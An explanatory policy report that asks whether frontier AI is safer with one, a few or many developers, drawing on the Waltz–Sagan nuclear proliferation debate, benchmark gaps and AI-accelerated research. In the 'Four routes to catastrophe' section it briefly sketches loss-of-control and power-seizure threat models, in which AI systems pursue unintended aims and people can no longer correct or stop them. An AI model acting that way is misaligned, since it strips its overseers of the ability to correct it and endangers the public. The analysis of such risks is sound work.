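# Is frontier AI safer with one developer, a few or many? What nuclear proliferation theory suggests

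## What is being counted when AI development is called concentrated or distributed

Frontier AI development is the training of AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. A handful of organisations do it, most of them American companies, and people who study the dangers of AI disagree over whether there should be fewer of them or more. Development is concentrated when one organisation, or one per state, does all frontier training, and distributed when several or many independent organisations do it. The disagreement is about catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, great-power war, permanent seizure of power or loss of human control.

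Political scientists have argued since 1981 about a similar question, whether more nuclear-armed states make the world safer. They can reasonably count only states, because each nuclear arsenal belongs to a government, so the number of armed states is also the number of arsenals. But private companies build most frontier AI, and one government can have authority over several of them. Counting AI developers therefore means asking both how many states have frontier AI and how many developers each of those states has.

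### How a developer trains a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determine the output. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. The developer runs a huge body of text through the network, has it predict the next fragment of each passage, measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. After trillions of predictions, the network can write prose and answer questions. The developer then sets it tasks with checkable results, such as writing programs that must pass a test, and adjusts the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. The product is a file of numbers. No engineer wrote the model's abilities line by line, and nobody can tell everything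 the model will do by reading the file.

This arithmetic, or "compute", takes specialised chips running for weeks or months in data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, though it marks the figure as speculative. It estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 and Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. If the estimates are right, Moonshot came close to GPT-5 within six months on less than a tenth of the compute. More compute also does not guarantee a better model. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 147, though Epoch AI estimates, again speculatively, that its training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

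Copying the finished weights costs next to nothing by comparison. Moonshot's larger Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). At one byte per weight, the 2.8-terabyte file fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone who has the file still needs a server full of advanced chips to run the model at a useful speed, but can skip the data collection, the failed experiments and the months of computing. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret and offer access over the internet.

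### States, and developers within a state

Counting developers, whether in one country or worldwide, doesn't show how many states have frontier AI. If the US government merged all the American frontier companies into one project and China did the same, each country would have a single developer, but two rival great powers would have frontier AI. If five American companies competed with one another and nobody abroad came near them, most people would call that distributed development, yet only one state would have frontier AI. Two developers worldwide might be two firms in California, under the same courts and regulators, or one project under Washington and one under Beijing.

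The border matters because a government can license, inspect or shut down any developer on its own territory, but can only use bargaining, sanctions, sabotage or force against one abroad. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two AI races, one among companies and one between superpowers, and finds no meaningful regulation of either. He puts the number of companies at "around five (perhaps just two—at most a dozen)".

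A change in the number of companies can still affect the race between the superpowers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) treats the race between Western projects separately from the race with China because a merger would reduce the first but might lead China to speed up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.) Technology also leaks from one country's companies to the other's. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, LessWrong, 2026) considers a case in which US companies agree to slow down and China makes no such deal. It divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a US-derived part. The US-derived part includes smuggled chips and espionage, but the post singles out distillation, which means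 training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Gains from distillation would presumably slow down along with the American models, so today's gap in months is a weak predictor of the gap during a slowdown.

### Four routes to catastrophe

How dangerous a given number of developers is depends on the type of disaster. One type is war between states. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI may attack before that happens, or a government that already has the advantage may start a war it expects to win. War is possible even if only one state has a frontier developer, since a nuclear-armed state without one could attack it.

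An accident or loss of control can begin inside a single company, when the developer trains or releases a system that does enormous unintended harm. At the extreme, AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend, and people can no longer correct or stop them.

Misuse by outsiders means that criminals, terrorists or a hostile government obtain a capable model by theft, download or subscription and use it for harm, such as attacking computer networks or designing a pathogen. The developer with the weakest safeguards matters most, because attackers need to obtain only one set of weights.

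In a seizure of power, the people who control an advanced AI system, whether company executives or heads of government, use it to take lasting control of a country or the world. They need an advantage that nobody else can match in time to stop them, but the seizure doesn't depend on an accident or a foreign enemy.

| Route | Number of states with frontier AI | Number of developers in each state |
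|---|---|---|
| War between states | Direct: decides which governments fear one another's AI | Indirect: a merger or a split can change the lead over other states |
| Accident or loss of control | Partial: rivalry between states makes slowing down costly | Direct: any developer can have the accident, and competitors may hurry one another |
| Misuse by outsiders | Partial: no single government has authority over all holders of weights | Direct: every developer is one more place from which weights can escape |
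| Seizure of power | Direct for world power: a foreign rival can resist | Direct for power at home: other developers can expose a plot or match its tools |

The same reform can therefore help in one row and hurt in another. Merging the American companies would leave a thief fewer targets and end the domestic race, but it would also remove the rivals best equipped to notice a plot inside the merged project. The merger's effect on war would depend largely on the lead, the gap in capability or time between the first developer or state and the next.

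### The field in late 2026

The United States and China are the two states with developers at or near the frontier, and each has several. American companies are ahead. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second with 62 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60.

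These rankings change quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, launched the current version of its index on 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's best model was eight points behind the leader. Three weeks later, Google was two points behind OpenAI's newest model. The order also depends on the test. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall on Epoch AI's index, but lost by 164 to 167 on software engineering. In Artificial Analysis's October results, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Moonshot each had a model that came first on at least one of the nine tests. An observer could therefore count two or three frontier developers in the world by a strict standard, or five or more by a lenient one.

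Moonshot, the only Chinese company among the five, placed first on a coding test. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are the other Chinese developers that appear regularly in such comparisons. "Chinese" and "open-weight" are different categories, though commentators often treat them as one because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Alibaba offers several models only as a service, according to Epoch AI's data, and OpenAI and Google have released smaller open-weight models.

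Estimates of the gap vary widely. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In computer attack and defence, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI safety institute had estimated it at four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) is at the optimistic end for Beijing, with a performance gap of about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gives a lag of up to nine months and points to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

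Estimates of the lag differ partly because they rely on different tests. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or by accident, to questions that are already on the internet. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of roughly four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. It places the smallest gap in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1. When the October revision of the Intelligence Index moved most of its weight to tests that are private or have hidden answers, the gap between the leader and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12. Moonshot had not yet released that model's weights. The best downloadable models, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32, which was 26 points below the leader. Private tests deserve more trust here, and on them the Chinese developers look further behind than the headline of "a few months"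 suggests. A percentage gap in scores, like China Daily's, cannot be converted into months.

High costs keep the number of frontier developers small. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Those sums cover more than training runs, but a newcomer to the frontier would need to spend on the same scale. It would also need scarce advanced chips, electricity and some of the elite engineers, whose number Ferguson puts in the hundreds. He puts the industry's capital spending over the next five years at up to $9 trillion. Catching up with last year's frontier is far easier, since the cost of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman (2026) in *The plunging price of thought*.

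### How far AI speeds up AI research

Developers now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, which could widen or narrow these gaps. The fullest outside examination is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in training compute did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed some 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

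The factor of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and may not apply well to messier work. Readers also can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

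If the estimate is right, the effect on the researchers themselves must be much larger than twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) explains why. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capability in this sense is the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add. If each supplied half of the old growth and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for total growth to double (½ + 3 × ½ = 2). Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these count equally and experimental compute does not speed up, progress in methods rises only with the square root of labour, so a threefold gain requires nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times. She raises it to perhaps ten because each further discovery is harder than the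 last, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. The result depends heavily on the assumed equal shares, and Cotra calls it very uncertain.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for such acceleration. It is met when progress is observed or expected at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra judged from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had also found it plausible that the models of mid-July were past the company's early warning threshold, while agreeing that they posed little catastrophic risk.

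If acceleration means the leading companies now advance twice as fast, a rival four months behind them lacks what used to be eight months of progress. It is less clear that one company could pull ahead of all the others this way. OpenAI's researchers also rely on AI, and their use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). The public models of OpenAI and Anthropic still score within a few points of each other. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that the companies hold stronger models they have not released, and the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when those models are included. A rival company or foreign government that has only the public scores could badly misjudge the lead.

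## The nuclear debate over whether more armed states are safer

Wars often begin because a government misjudges how strong its rival is. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, thought nuclear weapons made such misjudgments difficult. He argued that a world with more nuclear-armed states could therefore be more peaceful, a conclusion he himself called unusual. When he made this argument in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981), six or seven states had the bomb, compared with nine now. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, wrote the best-known reply, which contains three tests that we can also apply to AI development.

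### Waltz's case for gradual spread

Waltz began from the fact that no authority stands above states. Each has to provide for its own security, so a weapon's effect on the chance of war depends on how it changes a government's options. A government can dissuade an attacker either by defending, with fortifications and armies so strong that an attack would fail, or by deterring, which means threatening punishment that outweighs whatever the attacker hopes to gain. A state with a purely deterrent force can't stop incoming missiles but can destroy the attacker's cities afterwards.

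Leaders act more carefully when they have more to lose. Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia in 1853 and 1854, and they blundered into the Crimean War with little information. Kennedy and Khrushchev, who could have lost everything in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, were extremely cautious. Waltz's argument does not require leaders to be wise, or even especially rational, as long as they shrink from catastrophic risks. Nor does it require an attacker to be certain of retaliation, because even a modest chance of losing several cities outweighs almost any territorial gain.

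Nuclear weapons also make the consequences of a war easier to predict. The outcome of a conventional war depends on relative strength, which is hard to measure before the fighting starts, so both sides can expect to win. A government facing a nuclear power only has to estimate how many of its cities the other side could destroy, and an error of a factor of two hardly affects its conclusion. New technology doesn't change this balance much either. The British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906 because battleships fight one another. A state's old missiles don't have to fight a rival's newer ones, so they keep their value as long as enough of them would survive a first attack.

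Waltz thought states could easily meet that condition, which strategists call second-strike capability, meaning having forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate. Warheads are small enough to hide and move, so an attacker would have to know how many the victim had, where each one was, and that none would move before the attack. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee all of them. On this reasoning, a poor state could deploy ten real warheads and ten dummies and leave its enemies to guess the total. China's few and unreliable missiles could deter the Soviet Union because its ten largest cities held a quarter of its industrial capacity. Once a state can do that much damage, it gains nothing from building more weapons, so arms races become pointless.

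Waltz found little evidence for the common fear that new nuclear states would be less responsible than the old ones. Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, the standard examples of reckless rulers at the time, both became cautious when punishment threatened their hold on power. He thought weak states generally act more carefully than strong ones. He ended by writing that "the measured spread of nuclear weapons is more to be welcomed than feared".

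Quoting only the paper's subtitle, *More May Be Better*, leaves out two qualifications. First, Waltz defended "measured" spread, meaning gradual spread, which he thought was better than either no spread or rapid spread. Seven states had joined the nuclear club in 35 years, counting India and Israel, and he called that slowness "fortunate". It gave governments time to learn how to live with the weapons and the limits the weapons imposed. Second, he rejected the idea of promoting proliferation, though he criticised American policy for trying too hard to stop it.

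Waltz also thought two great powers more peaceful than many. With two, each knows where the danger lies and who has to deal with it, and each relies on its own strength. With several, alliances shift, responsibility blurs, and governments must guess at the combined strength of coalitions that may fall apart. Waltz could welcome more nuclear states only because he was sure that they would not become great powers. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had the economic, political and military resources for that. Smaller states could not match them by combining their arsenals, since no state would let an ally decide on its behalf to risk national suicide. He therefore pictured a safe world as one with two great powers in a stable balance and a slowly growing number of lesser states, each with just enough nuclear weapons to deter an invasion.

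He also set a lower standard of success than people usually remember. He accepted that a minor nuclear state might one day use its weapons, but judged that the damage would stay regional because the great powers would have strong reasons to stay out.

### Sagan's reply

The two men debated the question in a joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Sagan and Waltz, 1995), which shares its title with Waltz's paper. Sagan accepted that states have an interest in safe, well-protected arsenals, but argued that they do not reliably act on it. Military organisations control nuclear weapons, and large organisations follow routines, accept the first solution that is good enough, and pursue narrow targets at the expense of the purpose behind them. Their units also compete for money and status. A state can therefore end up with a dangerous arsenal even if its leaders are sane and the harm a war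 would do is obvious.

Sagan set out three requirements for stable deterrence between two rivals:

1. No preventive war during the transition. A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. The first state to get nuclear weapons must refrain from it while the second is still building its own.
2. Survivable forces. Both states need a second-strike capability.
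3. No accidental or unauthorised use.

Waltz had listed similar conditions in 1981, though he divided them differently. He required that part of a force appear able to survive an attack, that its survival not depend on firing early at what may be a false alarm, and that nobody be able to use the weapons by accident or without authority. He treated preventive war as a separate danger and thought it unlikely. The two men therefore nearly agreed on the tests but disagreed over whether real governments and armies would pass them. The next three sections apply the same tests to AI development.

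Sagan argued that military officers are more likely than civilians to favor preventive war because they are more inclined to think war inevitable, to prefer attacking, and to leave the aftermath to others. Senior American officers urged preventive war against the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, but Truman and Eisenhower refused. Sagan supported his argument about accidents with false alarms and other near-misses from the Cold War.

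Sagan's evidence on survivable forces is the most direct challenge to Waltz, who thought many states could hide their warheads. Armed forces would rather spend money on weapons than on protecting them. In the mid-1950s the US Strategic Air Command planned to send its bombers in a crisis to bases around the edge of the Soviet Union, where a surprise attack could have destroyed them on the ground. It had kept this practice from the Second World War, when nobody threatened its bases. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, pointed out the danger, but the command resisted them. According to Sagan, the plans changed only after the analysts bypassed the command and briefed senior air force leaders. The missile submarine, for decades the safest part of the American arsenal, met similar resistance. Navy leaders worried that it would take money from traditional programmes,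 and submariners thought their job was to sink ships.

Routines also expose hidden forces. *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* (Sagan, 2001) describes how the Soviet navy sent messages, many of them unencrypted, about its missile submarines through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk. A sign on the beach warned fishermen not to anchor there. An American submarine crew found and tapped the cable and learned the patrol orders, which let the US Navy trail the submarines that were supposed to guarantee Soviet retaliation. American photo-interpreters had found Soviet missile silos by the wide curves in the roads leading to them, since long missiles need room to turn. Decades later, Pakistani road crews built the same kind of wide turns outside the garages of a secret missile base at Sargodha.

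Sagan chose the United States as a hard case for his own theory. It has a professional military under strong civilian control, so problems that appear there should be worse elsewhere. But Waltz can answer that in each of these American cases someone outside the organisation stepped in, the forces did become survivable, and no enemy ever exploited the vulnerable period. Sagan conceded that the record does not show the United States almost launching a preventive war, and he compared the superpowers' survival to a walk across thin ice. Their survival is poor evidence of how large the risk was.

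If organisations are the problem, the remedy is an outside authority that can inspect and overrule them. But Sagan noted that American efforts to encourage civilian control in new nuclear states would work best where they were least needed. He also reversed the usual advice that newcomers should copy the superpowers' large forces on high alert. He wanted the United States and Russia to become more like some of the newcomers, with few weapons, warheads stored apart from the missiles, and civilians in charge of them.

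### Deliberate and accidental war in one model

Waltz and Sagan could both be largely right, because much of their argument concerns different kinds of war. *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (Intriligator and Brito, 1981), a formal treatment published in the same year as Waltz's paper, distinguishes deliberate war from accidental war. A government starts a deliberate war because it expects to gain, while an accidental war starts through a fault, a false alarm or an unauthorised launch. A new nuclear state is another possible aggressor, but it can also retaliate, which gives the existing nuclear powers an extra reason to hold back, so the risk of deliberate war can fall. Each new arsenal also adds a risk of accidental war, with no similar offset, so the total risk of war can rise or fall.

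If n nuclear states each have the same small yearly probability, p, of starting a deliberate war, the combined risk is roughly n × p. Adding another state lowers that risk only if p falls by more than 1/(n + 1) of its value. When the number of states rises from two to three, each must become more than a third less likely to attack. When it rises from nine to ten, each must become more than a tenth less likely. The table starts with five states and adds a sixth, with invented figures and an accident risk of 0.05 per cent per state.

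| Case | Each state's yearly chance of starting a war | Deliberate war, all states | Accidental war, all states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five states | 0.20% | 1.00% | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| Six states, slightly more cautious | 0.18% | 1.08% | 0.30% | 1.38% |
| Six states, more cautious | 0.16% | 0.96% | 0.30% | 1.26% |
| Six states, much more cautious | 0.15% | 0.90% | 0.30% | 1.20% |

In the second row, every government has become more careful, as Waltz predicted, but the world is more dangerous on both counts. In the third row, deliberate war has become rarer, but accidents cancel the gain. The sixth state makes the world safer only in the last row.

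Brito and Intriligator (1996) argue in *Proliferation and the Probability of War* that to predict whether more nuclear states will raise or lower the risk of deliberate war, a model has to predict how much each state's behaviour changes, not only in which direction. Waltz gave good reasons for the direction, but neither he nor Sagan estimated how large the change would be.

### The statistical record

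Political scientists have tried to estimate from past conflicts how nuclear weapons affect the risk of war. They usually take pairs of states year by year, record whether both, one or neither had nuclear weapons, and check whether a military dispute or a war began. They then use a regression to compare the groups while allowing for other influences on war, such as distance and relative power.

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found evidence for both sides. Disputes and war were more likely when only one of two states had nuclear weapons. War was much less likely when both had them, though smaller clashes remained possible. This fits the stability-instability paradox, the idea that two governments feel freer to fight minor wars when they trust the nuclear balance to prevent a major one.

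Bell and Miller (2015) cast doubt on this steep drop in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*. They noted that earlier work implied that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, a larger effect than any plausible theory needs. Estimates this extreme typically appear when a group in the data contains no wars, because an ordinary regression then pushes the estimated risk towards zero without limit, so the resulting figure means very little. Using methods they considered more appropriate, they found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but no more war, apparently because a state widens its interests once it has the bomb.

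"Not significantly less likely" does not mean equally likely. The nine nuclear states form only 36 of the more than 18,000 pairs of United Nations members, and war between any given pair is rare. With so little data, a real and fairly large effect could go undetected.

Governments also seek nuclear weapons because they already have dangerous enemies, so a simple comparison of armed and unarmed states may mistake the conflicts that led to the weapons for their effects. Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, tried to separate the two by modelling the decision to acquire weapons as well as its effects. They found that nuclear weapons raised a state's diplomatic standing without much affecting whether it fought. The coefficient for diplomatic recognition was 0.168, about five times its standard error of 0.033, and Fox and colleagues got the same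 figure when they reran the original data and code in 2020.

Other studies are narrower, and several find some restraint. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000, accounting for the fact that states do not enter crises at random. Opponents of nuclear states were slower to turn to violence, but nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. States still running weapons programmes were more prone to crises. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* reanalysed Bell and Miller's data with different assumptions about how pairs of states differ. The emboldening effect of nuclear weapons proved fragile, but there was a robust deterrent effect, with nuclear states less often the targets of military disputes. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier results disagree because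 they leave out indirect conflicts. They find that nuclear pairs are significantly more likely to engage in such conflicts.

The statistics on the transition to nuclear weapons are the most relevant to Sagan's first requirement. A cross-national analysis summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, an academic research programme, found that the risk of attack on a state rises as it gets closer to a bomb, especially in disputes over territory. The risk falls sharply once the state has the weapon, but not below the risk for states that never tried to get one, so the finding supports the case for deterrence less strongly than the drop alone suggests.

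Together, these studies support the modest claim that opponents handle a nuclear state with more care. They don't settle Waltz's question of whether a world with more nuclear states is safer, because a study of pairs can only show whether two given states fight less once they are armed. The number of pairs that have to stay peaceful also grows faster than the number of states. Going from five nuclear states to nine, an 80 per cent increase, raises the number of pairs from 10 to 36, a 260 per cent increase.

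### India and Pakistan

The scholar Devin Hagerty had called it an ironclad law that nuclear states do not fight wars with each other. The clearest test came in 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons. That May, Indian intelligence discovered Pakistani troops in mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India attacked them from the ground and the air for almost two months, and more than 1,000 soldiers died before Pakistan agreed in July to withdraw. Researchers commonly count a conflict as a war if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths, so Kargil lies near the boundary. Because the data include so few pairs of nuclear states, how researchers classify this one conflict can change a statistical result.

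Sagan attributed the war largely to the Pakistani army, whose planners focused on tactical surprise and neglected how India and other countries would react. They also apparently believed that the nuclear balance let them act in Kashmir with impunity, and it is unclear whether they fully briefed the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* disputes that the bomb explains Pakistan's boldness. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, argues that nuclear caution best explains why the fighting never became a full-scale war. Indian forces stayed on their own side of the Line of Control throughout. But India told the US government that it might have to attack Pakistan proper, and American satellites saw tanks and artillery being prepared for an attack. Sagan worried most that each government came away believing the other would back down next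 time if faced with enough resolve.

The two countries fought again in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May fired missiles at sites in Pakistan itself, which it had avoided in 1999. Both sides used missiles, drones and artillery, and Indian strikes hit several Pakistani air bases before a ceasefire on 10 May. Sagan had warned in 2001 that India had plans for such attacks, and that they could weaken Pakistan's control over its nuclear weapons and make its commanders feel they had to use the weapons or lose them. Pakistan did not use its nuclear weapons, and the fighting killed far fewer people than Kargil had.

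Waltz's defenders can point out that both conflicts stopped well short of what two armies of that size could have done. But Sagan's defenders can note that the limits are loosening, since India now strikes targets it left alone in 1999. Two conflicts are too few to show which tendency will prevail.

### What 77 quiet years can prove

The strongest evidence for nuclear optimism is that no nuclear war has happened since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear state in 1949, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds. If the yearly risk of nuclear war, p, were constant and each year were independent of the last, the chance of getting through 77 years without one would be (1 − p)⁷⁷, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3.8 per cent. By the usual standard of 95 per cent confidence, the record therefore rules out only yearly risks above about 3.8 per cent. At a yearly risk just below that,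 a nuclear war would happen about every 26 years on average.

Smaller risks are even harder to tell apart. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance of going 77 years without a nuclear war would be 46 per cent. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, it would be 93 per cent. Such a long peace is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk, even though the yearly risk is ten times smaller.

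The historical record is least informative about how the number of nuclear states affects the risk of war. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons between August 1949 and October 1952, when Britain tested its first. Those three years without a nuclear war are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 63 per cent. There have been nine nuclear states since North Korea's first test in October 2006, and those 20 years are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 14 per cent. These ranges are too wide to show whether two armed states are safer than nine. Conditions also changed so much between the two periods that even much longer ones would not allow a clean comparison. The rest of the debate is mostly reasoning about mechanisms, and how useful that reasoning is for AI depends on whether AI has the features those mechanisms need.

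### How far the comparison with AI carries

Writers on AI policy have borrowed heavily from nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that explicitly draw on it. These works cover the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Critics of this literature object that AI and nuclear weapons differ too much for the comparison to be very useful. They point to AI's many uses, its private developers, the difficulty of detecting software, the speed of AI progress, and the disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Some of these differences weaken Waltz's argument far more than Sagan's.

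Unlike a warhead, which has no civilian use, AI is a general-purpose technology, and companies sell the same model to programmers, hospitals and armies. Scholars in the review therefore tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, though it may include one over military AI. AI's general usefulness also weakens Waltz's case. He could welcome new nuclear states because a bomb does not make a country rich, so they would remain minor powers. Advanced AI might well make its owners rich, and strong in conventional ways too. Its spread could then produce several great powers, which Waltz thought would make war more likely.

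Private firms develop most frontier AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons almost from the start. Waltz argues that leaders of nuclear states are cautious because they would lose their own cities in a war. A company that causes a disaster may lose its business, and its executives may lose their jobs, but most of the victims will be other people. A second company also can't retaliate against a reckless first one in the way that a second nuclear state can, so in Intriligator and Brito's terms a new developer may add accident risk without adding much restraint. Sagan's reasoning applies better to AI companies because they, like militaries, have budgets, routines and departments with conflicting aims, and tend to learn only after failures. Their safety depends partly on whether an outside authority can see a dangerous practice and stop it, as the Strategic Air Command's did.

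The inputs to AI are hard to withhold. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is difficult to make and gives off radiation. Hatz reports that several proposals for AI treat advanced chips as the equivalent of nuclear material, because few companies can make them. But the two are only partly equivalent. Chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect, and the release of trained weights has no nuclear counterpart. Governments will probably find it harder to count AI developers than nuclear states, and harder to limit their number.

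A nuclear test marks a fairly clear line between having a bomb and not having one, but AI improves gradually. This undermines Waltz's easy calculation. A general can work out what three surviving warheads would do to Moscow, but nobody knows how much a four-month lead in AI would help in a war. AI systems may also have to fight each other. One model searches software for flaws to attack while another searches for the same flaws to repair, and the better one may win outright. A newer model can then make an older one useless, as the *Dreadnought* did to earlier battleships, so a state can't make itself secure by having "enough" AI.

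The speed of AI's spread makes this worse. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, and Britain followed three years later. Moonshot came close to GPT-5 within six months. This is rapid spread by Waltz's own standard, and he never defended rapid spread. He assumed governments would have decades to adapt, but with AI they would have only months.

Finally, AI has no single moment of use comparable to a nuclear explosion, which is unmistakable and easy to threaten punishment for. Hundreds of millions of people use AI on an ordinary day, and the step from use to abuse may be small, secret or hard to trace. Some of the worst outcomes would involve no decision to attack. Deterrence works on someone who is weighing an act, so it cannot deter a system that its developers have lost control of. Nor can anyone assume that the damage from a minor player would stay local,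 as Waltz did of a small nuclear war, because an engineered pathogen would spread.

Hatz replies to the critics that AI and nuclear technology need not be much alike for the comparison to be useful, since we can also learn from their differences. If a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI because AI is different, that is useful to know. She gives the example of proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. By examining them, scholars learned why the agency's methods would work badly on fast-changing software, and turned their attention to chips instead. Nuclear history also provides a vocabulary for strategic problems, and precedents such as the Baruch Plan that make bold proposals easier to discuss.

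Hatz's sample is skewed, and she is open about it. Her review excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendation for AI. Scholars who thought the comparison worthless would rarely write a paper that qualified, so the 43 works are better evidence of how people use the analogy than of how often it misleads them. Hatz also repeats a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work she reviews, that nuclear history is a sample of one.

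Still, her reply holds for the purpose of this report. Waltz's conclusion does not carry over to AI, because it depends on slow spread, easily measured damage and leaders who would suffer that damage themselves, and none of these can be relied on with AI. Sagan's three requirements assume much less. They are that no rival attacks during the transition, that each side could answer an attack, and that the people in charge can avoid a disaster nobody intended. The first may be the hardest to assess for AI. A state building a bomb becomes more dangerous to attack, and much safer to leave alone, on the day it has one, but with AI neither side may be able to tell when the equivalent point has been reached.

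## Attacking a rival before it gains a decisive lead

Preventive war, which Sagan's first requirement rules out, looks irrational at first. War harms both sides, so some division of what they are disputing should leave each better off than fighting. A declining state could accept a good deal while it is still strong, and the rising state could offer one to avoid war.

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed how the deal can fail even when both governments are rational and agree on who would win. The rising state can promise to share generously later, but no court will enforce the promise, and once that state is stronger it gains by demanding more. The declining state therefore has no reason to believe any bargain it is offered today. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect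 an invasion, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

German leaders in 1914 watched the Russian army grow and expected a stronger Russia to press their ally Austria-Hungary harder in the Balkans. Russia might gladly have promised restraint to avoid a war, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so it would have done little to reassure Germany. This problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not think it alone caused the First World War, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

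The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the surplus the two sides would share by not fighting. A rising state can compensate its rival for a slow decline a little at a time, but a sudden decline requires compensation all at once, possibly more than the rising state has to give. Powell found the same mechanism behind pre-emptive attacks, which a state makes because it thinks its rival is about to strike. If the state waits, it loses the advantage of striking first, which is also a sudden loss of power.

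### How large the shift has to be

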